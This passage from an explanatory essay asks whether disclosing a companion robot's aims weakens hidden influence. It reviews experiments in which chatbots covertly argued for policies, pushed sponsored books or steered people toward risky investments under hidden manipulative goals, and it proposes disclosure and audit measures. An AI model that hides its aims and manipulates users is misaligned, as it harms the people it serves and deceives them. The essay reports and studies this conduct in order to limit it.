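The company chose a shared code over what Skuler calls an internal "ethics police" that would have to approve every feature, which makes outside checks more important. The daily limit would be easy to check, because an auditor would need only the limit, a daily count of overtures, and the length of the conversations that followed.

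### Does disclosure spoil companionship?

The experiments suggest that the effect of disclosure on hidden influence depends on what people learn. Explaining the motive behind every remark would be tiresome, and Ruth might enjoy a joke less if the robot added that jokes tend to prolong her conversations. There would be little reason to accept this if disclosure didn't also weaken hidden influence.

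| Experiment | What people learned | Influence without disclosure | Influence with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | That the chatbot was an AI | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | That it was an AI, what it would argue for, and its instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Smith and colleagues | Which replies used a manipulative tactic, how, and for what hidden aim | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
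| Salvi and colleagues | That the chatbot would promote some books, and which were sponsored | 61% chose a sponsored book | 56% chose one |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy, and measured changes in their opinions on a 100-point scale. At least 98% of each group knew they were talking to an AI, even without a label, so labeling it as an AI gave them almost no new information. Learning about the chatbot's aim and methods halved its effect on participants' opinions.

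Smith and colleagues had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone towards risky investments. The warnings they tested had the largest effect in the table. But every participant used a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether similar warnings would also make people reject good advice.

The book labels made no significant difference, perhaps because readers had little reason to resist. After Wei and colleagues' participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved towards its position about as much as before. This is weak evidence because the study had only 24 participants and the disclosure always came halfway through.

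Disclosure made the chatbots less likeable. People who knew what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was trying to do rated it 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, though they were not significantly angrier and wrote slightly more messages than people who weren't told. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, trust in the chatbot's good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7. That drop was reasonable because the chatbot's intentions were bad, and an honest robot might lose less trust. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal, which may account for some of the coldness.

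Disclosure does not have to be constant, either. When Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people about an early version of their interface, most wanted to continue the conversation without repeated interruptions, and few used a permanent, detailed panel. The final version interrupted people once, then marked suspicious replies with small labels they could open. Ruth's robot could similarly explain once how it chooses its suggestions, play a short sound to mark any that benefit its maker, and give the full reason when she asks.

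In all these experiments, the chatbot had an aim that participants hadn't chosen, so they don't show whether disclosure would weaken a suggestion to walk that Ruth had asked for. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people may get used to a disclosure and stop responding to it. After a year, Ruth might no longer notice the short sound. An auditor can withhold suggestions at random without needing her to notice anything or having to interrupt her conversations.
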